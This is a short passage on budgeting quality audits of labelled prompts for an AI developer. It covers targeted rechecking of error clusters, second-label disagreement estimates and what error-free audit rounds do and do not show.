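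If the errors cluster in one kind of prompt, the extra checking can be limited to that kind. If most of the 12 errors involve unit conversions, people should check all prompts with unit conversions until a program can catch the mistake. One confirmed dangerous dose in the medical sample would justify checking the other 340 medical prompts, using labels set aside for the disputed prompts.

With the 200 second labels, the developer can estimate a disagreement rate of 25% to within about six percentage points. If the rate is much higher, the developer should spend less on first labels and more on clarifying requests or writing rules for contested topics. If labellers almost always agree, 50 second labels are probably enough, and the other 150 can go to new disputed prompts.

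An audit that finds no errors doesn't justify cancelling the next one. Three consecutive audits of 300 checks each, all without errors, limit the average error rate over those rounds to about 0.33%, but the next policy's error rate could be higher. The developer could reasonably keep the random audit at 300 checks instead of expanding it, and spend any extra money on the prompts where a single error would do the most harm.
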